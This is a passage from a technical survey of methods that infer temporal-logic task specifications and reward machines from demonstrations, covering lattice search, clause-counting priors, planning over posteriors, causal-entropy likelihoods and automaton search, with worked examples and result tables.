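Two skipped coffees are enough to reverse odds of 1000:1. This is partly because p is estimated as k/N, the competence that makes the demonstrations most probable under each candidate. A full Bayesian treatment would average over possible competences. If all competences are equally probable beforehand, averaging lowers the odds in the last row from 12:1 to about 3.6:1. The plug-in estimate overstates the case for tasks that every demonstration satisfies.

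The preference for tight specifications also has no built-in limit. The set containing only the demonstrated trajectories is the smallest that includes every demonstration, so it has the highest posterior weight. Vazquez-Chanlatte warned in 2022 that relying on the likelihood alone overfits in this way, and added a prior that exponentially favours small tasks. The 2017 method has a uniform prior over the tasks that pass the better-than-random test, so only the choice of candidates prevents overfitting.

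### Searching by subset

Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a specification is quick, but computing q is slow because it amounts to counting all the ways random actions could satisfy the specification. No known algorithm does this quickly in every case. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore designed a search that computes q for as few candidates as possible.

The search relies on two facts. First, if φ is a subset of φ′, random actions satisfy φ no more often than φ′. Second, for a fixed success rate p, D(p ‖ q) falls as q rises towards p, since its derivative with respect to q, (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), is negative for q below p. (The inequality printed in the paper's second lemma is reversed, but the lemma's proof and the algorithm both use the direction given here.) So if the same demonstrations satisfy two nested specifications, the smaller one scores at least as high, and the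 learner doesn't need to compute q for the larger one.

The candidates form a lattice, a diagram in which edges lead from each specification to the next larger ones that contain it. At the bottom is the specification that no trajectory satisfies, and at the top the one that every trajectory satisfies. The search works upwards:

1. Visit the candidates level by level, starting from the bottom.
2. Count how many demonstrations satisfy the current candidate.
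3. If any candidate directly below it has the same count, skip it. The one below is a subset with the same demonstrations, so it scores at least as high.
4. Otherwise compute q and the score, and keep the candidate if it is the best so far.

If the candidates form a single nested chain, the count can only stay the same or rise from one candidate to the next. With ten demonstrations, the count takes at most eleven values, so a chain of 1,000 candidates needs at most eleven computations of q. In a branching lattice, the number of computations is at most the number of demonstrations times the size of the largest group of candidates in which none contains another.

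These savings are possible only when the goal is to find just the best candidate. To normalise the posterior, the learner would need q for every candidate, including those the search skips.

### The gridworld experiment

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on one grid with four kinds of coloured tile: red for lava, yellow for recharging, blue for water and brown for drying. The robot's existing task was to recharge and avoid lava. A human operator gave five demonstrations to convey a second rule, that the robot must not recharge while wet.

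The candidates came from a small grammar of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The grammar combines the four colours with "and", "not" and "implies", along with three operators for the past: "historically" (at every step so far), "once" (at some earlier step) and "since". Removing specifications that no trajectory could satisfy left 930 candidates, including odd ones such as a requirement that the robot be wet before it enters lava. A program that solves logical constraints determined which candidates were subsets of which. This step can be slow, but the resulting diagram doesn't depend on the grid's layout, so the learner can reuse it on other grids with the same colours.

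The search took about 95 seconds and computed q for 172 candidates, or 18% of the total. It returned the rule that if the robot is on a yellow tile and has ever been on a blue one, then it has not touched blue since it last visited brown. In plain terms, a wet robot must dry off before it recharges, which is what the operator meant. (The grammar as printed has no way to build the "has ever been on a blue one" part, so the actual class was presumably slightly richer.)

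One correct answer shows that the method can work, but not how confident the learner should have been. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report the winning rule but not the probabilities of its rivals. With five demonstrations that all comply, a rival whose random success rate is 10% higher than the winner's still has 1/1.1⁵, or 62%, of the winner's probability. A few such rivals would leave the winner with less than half of the posterior. At the reported average of 0.4 seconds per computation, finding q for all 930 candidates would have taken about six minutes, so they could have computed the full posterior here. The version published in 2018 lists efficient summation over the whole class as future work.

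The result also depends on the pool of candidates, which the researchers wrote themselves, knowing which rule they hoped to find. In the public NIPS reviews of *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), a reviewer raised this objection and called the test problem toy-sized. The submitted version searched two diagrams of 127 candidates each, three times as fast as brute force. The published version searched 930 candidates about 5.5 times as fast as brute force, so the speedup grew with the pool, at least over this range. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) later dropped the hand-made pool and searched over finite automata directly.

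### Attempts that fail by chance

The only information the posterior uses from each demonstration is whether it succeeded. In an environment with chance events, it therefore treats a failed attempt the same as no attempt.

Suppose, for example, that the expert's task is to go up by the lift from the previous section, which works one time in five, rather than by the stairs. The expert chooses the lift on all ten trips and it works on two of them, so p is 0.2. Someone who chooses between lift and stairs at random succeeds one time in ten, so q is 0.1. The posterior weight of the correct task is then 2² × (8/9)⁸, or about 1.6, compared with 1 for the trivial specification that every trajectory satisfies, so the ten trips provide almost no evidence for the correct task. A likelihood based on the expert's choices could give a ratio of up to 2¹⁰, since a random actor would choose the lift ten times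 in a row only once in 1,024 tries. The fitted model also predicts that this expert takes the stairs on 44% of trips.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia therefore restricted the 2017 model to environments without chance events and to open-loop agents, which choose all their actions in advance. In 2019 they replaced the model with a causal-entropy version.

### Violation costs instead of probabilities

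Another method does take failed attempts into account. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) looks for temporal-logic formulas that explain a demonstrator's behaviour in environments with chance events. It measures how badly a trajectory breaks a formula by its violation cost, which is the smallest number of time steps, discounted over time, that must be deleted for the rest to satisfy the formula. For a task such as "always stay in the office", a brief absence has a lower violation cost than never going there, whereas a yes-or-no measure treats both as failures.

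A good formula here has a much lower violation cost for the demonstrator than for a random actor. The demonstrator's cost can be computed in two ways. The state-based version uses the states the demonstrator visited. The action-based version works out which actions the demonstrator takes in each state of the product of environment and automaton, then computes the expected cost of acting that way.

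Kasenberg and Scheutz first compared the state-based and action-based versions in SlimChance, an environment with a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state 1% of the time, and the only other action never does. A demonstrator with the task "always be in the good state" chose "try" at every step of three ten-step demonstrations and reached the good state once. They ran a genetic search, which repeatedly mutates and recombines formulas, 20 times with each version. The state-based version found the correct formula in two runs. In the other 18, it settled on a formula that nothing can satisfy, which had the same score and length as the correct one. The action-based version found the correct formula in all 20 runs.

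Their second test used a cleaning robot in an environment with 77 states. In every run, both versions found "the room is always clean" instead of the formula that had generated the demonstrations. Kasenberg and Scheutz say this is arguably a better description because it is shorter and leads to identical behaviour. A single action-based run took about nine hours on average. They concede that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could probably handle both tests faster, because a reward on states can express either task.

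The method has no likelihood. Each run returns a set of formulas for which no alternative is both shorter and better at explaining the behaviour, and the user has to choose among them. In SlimChance, the correct formula had an action-based score of −0.46, where lower is better. A longer formula, "always in the good state now or at the next step", scored −0.94 and appeared alongside it in five runs. The scores rank the two formulas but don't give the odds between them, so a learner can't combine the scores with a prior or work out how many more demonstrations it would need to decide between the formulas.

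## 2018–2021: Priors over temporal-logic formulas and acting on the whole posterior

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave every candidate task the same prior probability and reported only the best one. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a prior that generates formulas piece by piece and a sampler that returns a set of formulas with a probability for each. Follow-up papers used those probabilities to plan a robot's actions and to decide what to ask the demonstrator.

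### A template with three kinds of clause

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of events with "and", "or" and "not", plus operators for time. G p means p holds at every step from now on, and F p means p holds at some step, now or later. p U q, read "p until q", means q happens at some point and p holds at every step before that. For example, F coffee ∧ F office ∧ (¬office U coffee) requires the expert to visit both rooms and to stay out of the office until they reach the coffee room.

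Shah and colleagues only consider formulas that join clauses of three kinds:

- G τ, for a condition τ that must always hold, such as keeping clear of a table's centrepiece.
- π → F ω, for a subtask ω that the demonstrator must eventually complete if the condition π holds at the start. A dessert spoon, for instance, has to reach the table only if there is dessert.
- π → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), for an ordering in which ω₁ must come before ω₂.

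The learner is given the labelling function and lists of the possible conditions and subtasks. It must infer which conditions matter, which subtasks are required and which orderings apply.

The template can't express some simple tasks. An early visit to the office doesn't affect the reward machine for "coffee, then office", but it violates the ordering clause. The formula that matches the machine is F(coffee ∧ F office), which the template excludes because it nests one F inside another. Ordering clauses also concern only the first time each subtask happens, so they can't express a return to the starting region at the end, as in the third task of Memarian and colleagues.

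### Priors over orderings

The prior is a program that builds a formula by making random choices. In Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations*, the journal version of the method, each condition and each subtask enters the formula with probability 0.8. One of three programs then draws the orderings:

- The single-chain program puts all subtasks in one random order.
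- The several-chains program shuffles the subtasks and cuts the sequence after each one with probability 0.3. Order matters within a piece but not between pieces.
- The forest program inserts subtasks one at a time. A subtask starts a new tree with weight 5 or joins an existing tree with weight equal to that tree's size, and the program then repeats the choice inside the chosen tree. Each subtask must come before everything below it.

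With eight subtasks, these programs can produce 40,320, 394,353 and 4,782,969 sets of orderings. Choosing the single chain is therefore a strong assumption, and it excludes the right answer whenever the real task doesn't fix the order of every subtask.

The sampler is a random walk over formulas, like PolicyWalk's walk over reward vectors. Suppose the demonstrator completes subtask 1 before subtask 2 in one demonstration and reverses them in another. The walk starts at "do both, in any order" and draws "do both, 1 before 2" from the prior. The new formula explains the first demonstration slightly better but contradicts the second, so the walk almost always rejects it. If both demonstrations had shown 1 before 2, the walk would have accepted it. (The paper prints an acceptance rule based on the ratio of posteriors. With proposals from the prior, that rule would count the prior twice, and the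 standard rule uses the ratio of likelihoods. The software presumably makes this correction.)

### A likelihood that counts clauses

A formula with N clauses has 2^N possible patterns of true and false clauses, and only one of them makes the whole formula true. If all patterns were equally likely under random behaviour, random actions would satisfy the formula with probability q = 2^−N. A demonstrator who always succeeds has competence p = 1, and the factor p/q from the previous section becomes 2^N. The likelihood of a demonstration is therefore

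P(ξ | φ) ∝ 2^N if ξ satisfies φ, and ε if it doesn't,

where ε is a small constant. Shah and colleagues note this link to the maximum entropy model themselves. Each extra clause doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies it.

Suppose an expert puts eight pieces on a dinner table, and the only real rule is that the large plate comes before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. This takes three clauses in the template, which also includes "large plate before bowl". Under the several-chains prior, having no orderings is about ten times as probable as the real rule. Each correct demonstration multiplies the odds for the real rule by 2³ = 8, so after two demonstrations the real rule is favored by about 6 to 1.

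But specifying the complete order in which the expert happened to place the eight pieces takes 28 clauses. After a single demonstration, the formula that requires exactly that order is about 3 million times more probable than the real rule, even though its prior probability is ten times lower. Only a demonstration in a different order can correct this, so the method depends on demonstrators varying whatever they are free to vary.

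The method needs no model of the environment, so the likelihood is trivial to compute and easy to reuse in a new domain. However, 2^−N can be far from the real success rate of random actions. For example, "large plate before bowl" follows from the other two orderings, so placing the pieces at random satisfies the real rule one time in six, while 2^−N gives one in eight. For the complete order, the real rate is 1 in 40,320, but 2^−N gives 1 in 268 million.

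The real success rate also depends on how much time the expert has. In the corridor from the first section, "coffee before office" has three clauses and "reach the office" has one, so under clause counting a successful coffee run always favours the stricter formula by a factor of 4. With a limit of three steps, the real success rates differ by a factor of 5. With a very long limit, a random walker almost certainly visits both rooms and reaches the coffee room first half the time, so the factor falls to 2. Clause counting therefore overstates the evidence in a long episode. Like the 2017 model, it also ignores the actions of an expert who failed by bad luck.

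### Waypoints and dinner tables

In the simulated tests, an agent moved through a plane with five threats to avoid and four or five waypoints to visit. When the agent had to visit four waypoints in a fixed order, clause counting recovered the formula better than a likelihood that treats all satisfied formulas alike. That likelihood left most of the posterior on simple, uninformative formulas. The several-chains prior eventually recovered the exact formula, but the forest prior, which favours longer chains, had not recovered it after 30 demonstrations. When only three of five waypoints had a fixed order, the true formula was in the top five under both priors after ten or more demonstrations. With no required order, it was first under both after ten demonstrations.

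In the table-setting test, six people gave 71 demonstrations using up to eight pieces, while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the demonstrators' wrists. The true formula had 12 clauses: one for avoiding the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the plates and bowl. With the several-chains prior, the true formula was among the five most probable for every number of demonstrations tested. The forest prior added orderings that weren't part of the task. After all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula still required the fork to come before the spoon, although four demonstrations broke that rule.

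This last result is hard to reconcile with the method's design, in which Shah and colleagues chose ε so that one violation would cancel four successes. The fork clause gains a factor of 2 from each of 67 demonstrations, but under the four-for-one rule it should lose a factor of 2^256 from the four violations. The printed formula for ε gives about 103 for this task. If the program used that number directly in place of 2^N, the four violations would lead to a loss of only about a factor of 2.5 million, and the fork clause would be strongly favored. The sampler may also have missed the better formula in its 10,000 samples. Either way, the published probabilities are a weak guide to how much a demonstrator's mistakes should count.

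The headline accuracy of over 90% is the number of clauses that the inferred and true formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. A formula can therefore score above 90% and still contain an error. For example, one with all 12 correct clauses and the needless fork clause scores 12/13, or 92%. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018) also objected that the tasks were too simple for the paper's motivation, which was that people can often judge a task before they can perform it.

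### Learning from unacceptable examples

The journal version adds examples that an expert has marked as unacceptable. Of the 2^N ways a formula's N clauses can be true or false, 2^N − 1 make the formula false, so a formula that correctly rejects such an example receives a likelihood proportional to 2^N/(2^N − 1). This ratio is 2 for a formula with one clause but only 1.0002 for one with 12. Unacceptable examples therefore do little to separate long formulas that all reject them, and mainly count against formulas that are too loose. The learner still needs an acceptable example that violates a needless clause to remove that clause.

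Shah and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated air-combat exercises that an expert had marked as successes or failures on three objectives. They compared it with a transformer neural network using F1 scores, which fall with missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. In the 2023 results, the transformer scored higher on two objectives (0.86 against 0.67, and 0.75 against 0.71) and lower on the third (0.83 against 0.88).

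When the training data contained only successes, the transformer labelled every test exercise a success. The Bayesian method still detected 63%, 100% and 63% of the failures, because it favours strict formulas, which can rule out exercises even when the training data contains no failures. This bias also produced needless clauses. For the objective of keeping friendly losses below 25%, the most probable formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, because this usually happened in successful exercises.

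### Compiling a weighted set of formulas into one machine

An agent with a posterior over tasks still has to choose one course of action. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) turns the whole weighted set of formulas into a single reward machine. It was already known that individual formulas have equivalent machines, as Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) had proposed reward machines as a common form for rewards written in LTL and other formal languages.

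The construction works as follows:

1. Track what remains to be done under each formula. After a visit to the coffee room, F coffee ∧ F office ∧ (¬office U coffee) reduces to F office. After an early visit to the office, it reduces to "false".
2. Use the list of these remainders, one per formula, as the machine state.
3. Starting from the original formulas, follow every possible event label and keep only the lists that can occur.
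4. When every formula has been decided, give a reward that depends on which ones the agent satisfied.

This is the side-by-side machine from the first section. It stays manageable in practice because formulas from one posterior share many clauses, so most combinations of their states never occur. For a table-setting task, a posterior with 25 formulas produced a machine with 3,025 states.

Shah and colleagues offer four ways to set the final reward. Each counts a satisfied formula as +1 and a broken one as −1.

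- "Most likely" counts only the most probable formula.
- "Maximum coverage" adds up the scores of all formulas, ignoring their probabilities.
- "Minimum regret" weights each score by the formula's probability.
- "Chance constrained" does the same but keeps only the most probable formulas, adding them in order until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk.

The criteria can disagree when formulas conflict. In an example with invented probabilities, formula A is "reach the office and never enter the coffee room" (0.45), formula B is "visit both rooms in any order" (0.30), and formula C is "visit both rooms, coffee first" (0.25). With an accepted risk δ of 0.3, the chance-constrained criterion keeps A and B.

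| Route | Satisfies | Most likely | Coverage | Regret | Chance constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office only | A | **+1** | −1 | −0.10 | **+0.15** |
| Office, then coffee | B | −1 | −1 | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Coffee, then office | B and C | −1 | **+1** | **+0.10** | −0.15 |

The most likely formula sends the agent straight to the office, although that route has a 55% chance of being wrong. Minimum regret sends it for coffee first, because B and C together outweigh A. If A had probability 0.6, minimum regret would switch to the direct route, but coverage would still choose coffee because it counts formulas and ignores their probabilities. The chance-constrained criterion drops C, so it also chooses the direct route. Its name is misleading here, because δ caps the probability of failure at 30% only if the agent can satisfy every formula the criterion keeps.

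When the formulas are compatible, the choice of criterion matters less. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, three formulas with probabilities 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35 each require a visit to a different place. The agent visits all three places under the coverage or regret criterion, the first and third under the chance constraint with δ = 0.3, and only the first under the most likely formula.

Minimum regret has the clearest justification of the four criteria because it maximises the probability that the agent satisfies the true formula, assuming the posterior is right. Ramachandran and Amir used the same reasoning to plan for the mean reward, and the combined machine lets it be applied even when the candidates have different transitions.

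In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on the posterior from 30 of the table-setting demonstrations. They chose this posterior because it was the most uncertain. The true formula ranked only fourth of 25. They trained a policy for each criterion and ran it 20,000 times in simulation.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Machine states | Runs that broke a rule | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
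| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the real orderings, so a robot that followed it broke the rules in half of its runs. Adding the next two formulas almost eliminated the violations. This is strong evidence against relying on the most probable formula, at least for this task. Table setting is a favourable case, however, because a robot that follows needless orderings still sets the table correctly and only loses variety, as the last column shows. In a task where every extra constraint adds time or reduces reward, planning for all 25 formulas could hurt performance substantially.

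### Asking about the uncertain cases

A robot can also use its posterior to choose what to ask. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot receives two demonstrations, performs the task in a way whose probability of being acceptable is as close as possible to 50% under its posterior, and asks the teacher whether the performance was acceptable. In the invented example, the office-only route has a 45% chance of being acceptable. If the teacher accepts it, B and C become very improbable. If the teacher rejects it, A becomes very improbable, and the clause-counting rule for unacceptable examples leaves B at about 58% and C at about 42%.

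In simulation, Shah and colleagues compared these questions with the same number of extra demonstrations, using 200 randomly drawn tasks for each number of questions from one to six. Both methods produced similarly narrow posteriors, but the posteriors from demonstrations alone were less similar to the true formula. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations push the posterior towards formulas that are too strict, as the clause-counting arithmetic predicts. A narrow posterior from this likelihood is therefore not good evidence that the learner has identified the task.

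They also had 27 people teach a robot to set a table, with two demonstrations and three questions each. The robot set the table correctly in all its test runs, but the most probable formula matched the true one for only 16 of the 27. The simulations and the inference both assume that the teacher's verdicts are always right.

### Bayesian formulas as reward machines in 2025–2026

Yu, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Constructing LTL-based Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Approach*, also translate formulas into reward machines, but to help an agent with sparse rewards learn faster. They infer the LTL specifications with a Bayesian method and report that the method quickly produces robust machines even from noisy data in partially observable environments. Faster learning would show that a machine is useful, but not that it matches what an expert wanted.

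Other recent work models uncertainty in the demonstrations or the environment rather than in the formula. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) treats each recorded trace as one of a group of traces that might have occurred. It uses an optimiser to find a minimal formula that at least one trace in each group satisfies, but assigns that formula no probability. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) takes the formula as given and keeps a probability distribution over the environment's dynamics, which clause counting leaves out.

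## 2019–2023: Demonstrators who react to chance, and searching all automata

Clause counting and the 2017 formula with two success rates depend only on whether a trajectory satisfies a specification, so they extract little information from an expert who chose well but was unlucky. In 2019, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia introduced a likelihood based on what the expert could know when choosing each action. They could score any given specification in an environment with chance events, but had no method for deciding which specifications to score. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. addressed that problem in 2021 with a search over finite automata.

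### Failed attempts as evidence

In the opening example of the 2019 paper, a robot on a grid heads for a yellow recharging tile while wind sometimes pushes it downwards. The attempt fails, but the robot's choices before and after the gust still suggest that it wanted to reach yellow and avoid red. The 2017 model can't support this conclusion, because it treats any failure by a better-than-random demonstrator as evidence against the specification, whatever the cause.

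In the 2019 model, the expert receives a reward of λ, the rationality coefficient, at the end of a successful episode and 0 after a failure. The soft Bellman recursion of maximum causal entropy gives the probability of each action after each possible history, and the likelihood of a demonstration is the product of these probabilities. The learner adjusts λ until the modelled expert's probability of success equals the competence p. This is quick because the success rate always rises with λ.

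In the lift example from the section on yes-or-no tasks, the expert's task is to go up by the lift, which works one time in five, and the expert chooses it on all ten trips. An expert who takes the lift with probability 0.9 has a competence of 0.18, which corresponds to a λ of about 11. The ten choices then have probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, compared with 0.001 for random choices. They therefore favour the correct task over the trivial one by about 357 to 1, up from 1.6 to 1 under the 2017 formula.

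This works only if the learner chooses the competence sensibly. Suppose the learner sets p to the observed success rate. If the lift works on two of the ten trips, p is 0.2, which requires an infinite λ, and the odds are 1,024 to 1. If it works only once, p is 0.1, the success rate of random choice, so λ is 0 and the ten trips provide no evidence. If it works three times, no value of λ fits, because even a perfect expert succeeds only one time in five. With few demonstrations, fitting p to the success rate brings back the dependence on luck that the causal model was meant to remove. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. recommend estimating competence from the data only when there are many demonstrations, and fixing it in advance otherwise.

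### From a decision tree to a decision diagram

Whether a specification is satisfied depends on the whole history, so the recursion seems to need a separate value for every history. With |A| actions, k possible outcomes per action and τ steps, there are up to (|A|·k)^τ complete histories. A robot that has four actions and may slip on each one has 8¹⁰ histories after ten steps, or about 1.07 billion.

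Most of this tree is redundant. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia shrink it by merging identical subtrees and removing any decision whose branches all lead to the same subtree.

The corridor from the first section is small enough to work through by hand. The task is "coffee, then office" within three steps, and only left, right, right succeeds. The full tree has seven decisions and eight leaves. If the expert starts by going right, all four continuations fail, so that half of the tree reduces to a single "failure" leaf. Both continuations after left, left also fail and reduce to the same leaf. The reduced tree has three decisions and two leaves.

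The recursion has to account for the decisions that the second rule removes. A choice between two options of equal value v has a soft value of v + ln 2, because the log-sum-exp adds a bonus for having a choice. The "failure" leaf that follows an initial step to the right replaces two such choices, so its value is 2 ln 2. With this correction, the coffee run has probability e^λ/(e^λ + 7), the same as in the full tree. A competence of 0.9 then gives λ = ln 63 ≈ 4.1. This matches the 2017 model, as expected when nothing happens by chance.

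To use existing software, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia write each action as a string of bits and each chance outcome as the result of fair coin flips. A slip with probability 1/32, for instance, happens when five coins all land heads. The reduced tree then becomes a binary decision diagram, a standard data structure for functions of yes-or-no inputs. If the environment needs c coins per step and a finite-state machine with state set U can check the specification, the number of nodes is at most

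τ · (log₂|A| + c) · 2^c · |A| · |S| · |U|.

This bound grows linearly with the number of steps τ, while the tree grows exponentially, because the environment state and the machine state replace the full history, as in the product process. In the corridor with a limit of 20 steps, the tree has about a million leaves, but the expert can be in only seven product states at each step, so 140 values are enough. As Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia remark, a learner who already has the machine could run the recursion on the product process with a step counter. The diagram's advantage is that it merges equivalent histories automatically, even across steps. It can't help if the specification requires a machine with exponentially many states.

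### The reward for success

Paying 1 for success and 0 for failure is an arbitrary choice, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia show that it doesn't affect the likelihood. If success pays a and failure pays b, an expert with competence p earns

a·p + b·(1 − p)

on average. As long as a and b differ, each value of p corresponds to exactly one average reward. (The paper only excludes the case in which both are zero, but any two equal values would make the average uninformative.) The policies that match the expert's average reward are therefore the same policies that match the expert's success rate, and the one with the highest causal entropy is the same too. If the gap between success and failure doubles, the fitted λ halves.

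This result depends on fitting λ separately for each specification. If the learner uses the same λ for every specification, the size of the reward matters again, as it does in Ramachandran and Amir's model.

### Eight specifications compared

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the likelihood on an 8 by 8 grid where the agent slips to the left with probability 1/32. The task combined the three rules from the 2017 gridworld (recharge, avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet) with a limit of ten steps. Five of the six demonstrations succeeded. In the sixth, the agent kept slipping and ran out of time before it could dry off. The learner received no label showing which demonstration had failed.

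They scored every combination of the three rules, fitting the competence to the observed success rate each time. The last column gives the natural log of the likelihood relative to random actions.

| Specification | Nodes in the diagram | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | −22 |
| Recharge | 1,628 | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 850 | −10 |
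| Avoid lava; recharge | 523 | 4 |
| Avoid lava; don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | −2 |
| Recharge; don't recharge while wet | 1,842 | 15 |
| All three rules | 577 | 27 |

The real task ranked first despite the failed demonstration. Its likelihood is e¹² (about 160,000) times that of the runner-up. With equal priors on these eight specifications, it would have more than 99.99% of the posterior. But all eight are combinations of the same three correct rules, so the test didn't include rivals that would be hard to rule out, such as one with a slightly different rule about drying.

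A rule's effect on the score also depends on the other rules it is combined with. Adding "avoid lava" to "recharge" lowers the score by 1, but adding it to "recharge; don't recharge while wet" raises the score by 12. On its own, "avoid lava" scores far worse than random actions, probably because an expert who only wanted to avoid lava in a slippery grid would stay well away from it, while these demonstrators had to pass near it to recharge.

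Each diagram took at most two seconds to build. The largest has 1,913 nodes, fewer than the 2,560 entries that an explicit product process with a step counter would need for each machine state. The theoretical bound is very loose here, at more than half a million nodes per machine state.

A second comparison used only the failed attempt from the opening example, with the competence fixed at 0.9. The causal model made the real task more than three times as likely as "avoid lava", "recharge" or no requirement. If these four are equally probable beforehand, the real task gets at least half of the posterior, which is reasonable after one failure. The 2017 model ranked the real task last, with a relative log likelihood of −3.17, against −3.16 for "recharge" and −2.83 for "avoid lava". (These values fit the 2017 formula only as base-2 logarithms, because at a competence of 0.9 the natural logarithm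 can't fall below −2.3.) The real task is the strictest, so random actions satisfy it least often, and the 2017 model therefore penalises failing it most.

### Searching by relabelling paths

The 2019 paper leaves open which specifications to score and what prior to give them. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS) answers both questions for deterministic finite automata, machines that read a sequence of event labels and accept or reject it. There are infinitely many such automata, and a small change to a transition table can change the likelihood unpredictably, so the search needs guidance about what to change.

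DISS gets this guidance from the paths the expert could have taken but didn't. If a shortcut would have completed the task under the current candidate, the expert's detour looks odd, but labelling the shortcut as a failure would explain the detour. Finding a small automaton that agrees with a list of labelled sequences is a well-studied problem with good software, so DISS can search over the labels and use a solver to find the automaton.

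The two-route fork from the section on likelihoods is enough to illustrate the steps. The only demonstration takes the coffee route, λ is 10, and the current candidate is "reach the office".

The surprise of a demonstration is −ln P, where P is its probability under the candidate. Both routes satisfy "reach the office", so the coffee route has probability 1/2 and a surprise of 0.69.

The search merges the demonstrations into a **prefix tree**, which branches where they diverge. With a single demonstration, the tree is one line from the fork through the coffee corner to the office. Every other path follows the tree up to the last point they share, called the path's pivot. The direct route's pivot is the fork.

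The **pivot value** of a point is the combined soft value of everything that could have happened there but doesn't appear in the demonstrations. For a choice by the expert, this is the log-sum-exp over the actions not taken, and for a chance event, it is the average over the outcomes that didn't occur. At the fork, the pivot value is 10, the value of the direct route. The pivot values determine the probability of every demonstrated action, so the automaton affects the surprise only through them.

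**Gradient.** An automaton has no derivative, but the surprise does have a derivative with respect to each pivot value. For pivot k it is

Σ [P(leave the tree at k, starting from i) − P(leave the tree at k, starting from j)],

where the sum runs over all demonstrated actions and each action leads from point i to point j. At the fork, the first probability is 1/2 and the second is 0, because an expert who has taken the coffee route can no longer leave at the fork. The derivative is +1/2, so lowering the fork's pivot value would reduce the surprise. At the end of the line, it is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so raising that value would also help.

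**Choosing a path to relabel.** Relabelling a successful path as a failure always lowers the value of its pivot, and the reverse change raises it. The search picks a pivot at random, favouring those with large derivatives. (The paper prints this preference with the wrong sign, which Vazquez-Chanlatte corrects in his 2022 thesis.) The search then draws a path that leaves the tree at that pivot and has the label that needs to change. It draws the path from the modelled expert's policy because relabelling a probable path has the largest effect. In the example, it labels the direct route a failure.

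The smallest automaton that rejects "office" rejects everything, so neither route earns a reward and the surprise is still 0.69. But the coffee route now counts as a failure, and the derivative at the end of the line is still negative, so the next round labels the coffee route a success. The smallest automaton that accepts "coffee, office" and rejects "office" has two states and represents the task "fetch coffee". It gives the demonstration a probability of 0.99995.

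"Coffee, then office" gives the demonstration the same probability as "fetch coffee", because both routes end at the office. The search picks "fetch coffee" only because it is smaller, and no further demonstrations at this fork could distinguish the two.

**Annealing.** Some of the conjectured labels will be wrong, so the search must be able to undo them. It uses simulated annealing, which always accepts a better candidate and accepts one that is worse by ΔU with probability exp(−ΔU/T). The temperature T starts near 100 and falls to 1 over 100 rounds. At the start, a candidate worse by 10 has a 90% chance of being accepted, while at T = 1 the chance is less than one in 20,000. Every ten rounds, the search returns to the labels that produced one of the best automata so far. The version in the thesis does this every 30 rounds and also deletes old labels at random, so labels tend to survive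 only if the search keeps proposing them.

### Description length as a prior

The quantity U in the annealing rule is the energy of an automaton, and the posterior is proportional to e^(−U). In the 2021 paper,

U = size + surprise,

where the size is the number of bits needed to write down the automaton. The encoding lists the number of states, the accepting states and the transitions that lead to a different state. Each further bit therefore makes an automaton e times less probable beforehand. The thesis divides the size by 50, on the reasoning that the task shouldn't need much more than 50 units to describe. It puts the true automaton in the experiments at about 40.

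These two priors lead to very different posteriors. Ten extra units of description make an automaton 22,000 times less probable under the first prior but only 1.2 times less probable under the second. Under the first, a few demonstrations can't establish a complicated rule unless that rule makes them much more likely than a simpler one does. The second prior hardly distinguishes between automata of similar size. The thesis version still finds small automata, largely because its solver lists them first and its sampler strongly favours them.

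The weaker prior also can't be normalised over all automata. At most 2ⁿ automata have an encoding of n bits, so weights of e^(−n) have a finite sum, but weights of e^(−n/50) fall much more slowly than the number of automata grows, so their sum is infinite. The demonstrations don't make it finite, because episodes in the experiments last at most 15 steps, and infinitely many automata differ only on longer sequences and so have the same likelihood. The thesis's weights therefore define a posterior only if the learner also limits the automata's size.

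### Two tests on a grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. tested DISS on an 8 by 8 grid where wind pushes the agent down with probability 1/32. The task consisted of the same three rules. In one of the two demonstrations, the agent went straight to a recharging tile. In the other, it slipped into the water, visited a drying tile and continued towards a recharging tile.

In the first test, the learner received both demonstrations in full and could choose any automaton over the four tile colours. In the second, it received only the beginning of the slipping demonstration, ending before the agent recharged, and the requirements that the agent recharge and avoid lava. Both tests used a rationality coefficient of 10, but setting the competence as close as possible to 0.8 for each candidate gave nearly the same results. The learner ignored white tiles and treated repeated visits to one colour as a single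 visit, which favours automata that don't count.

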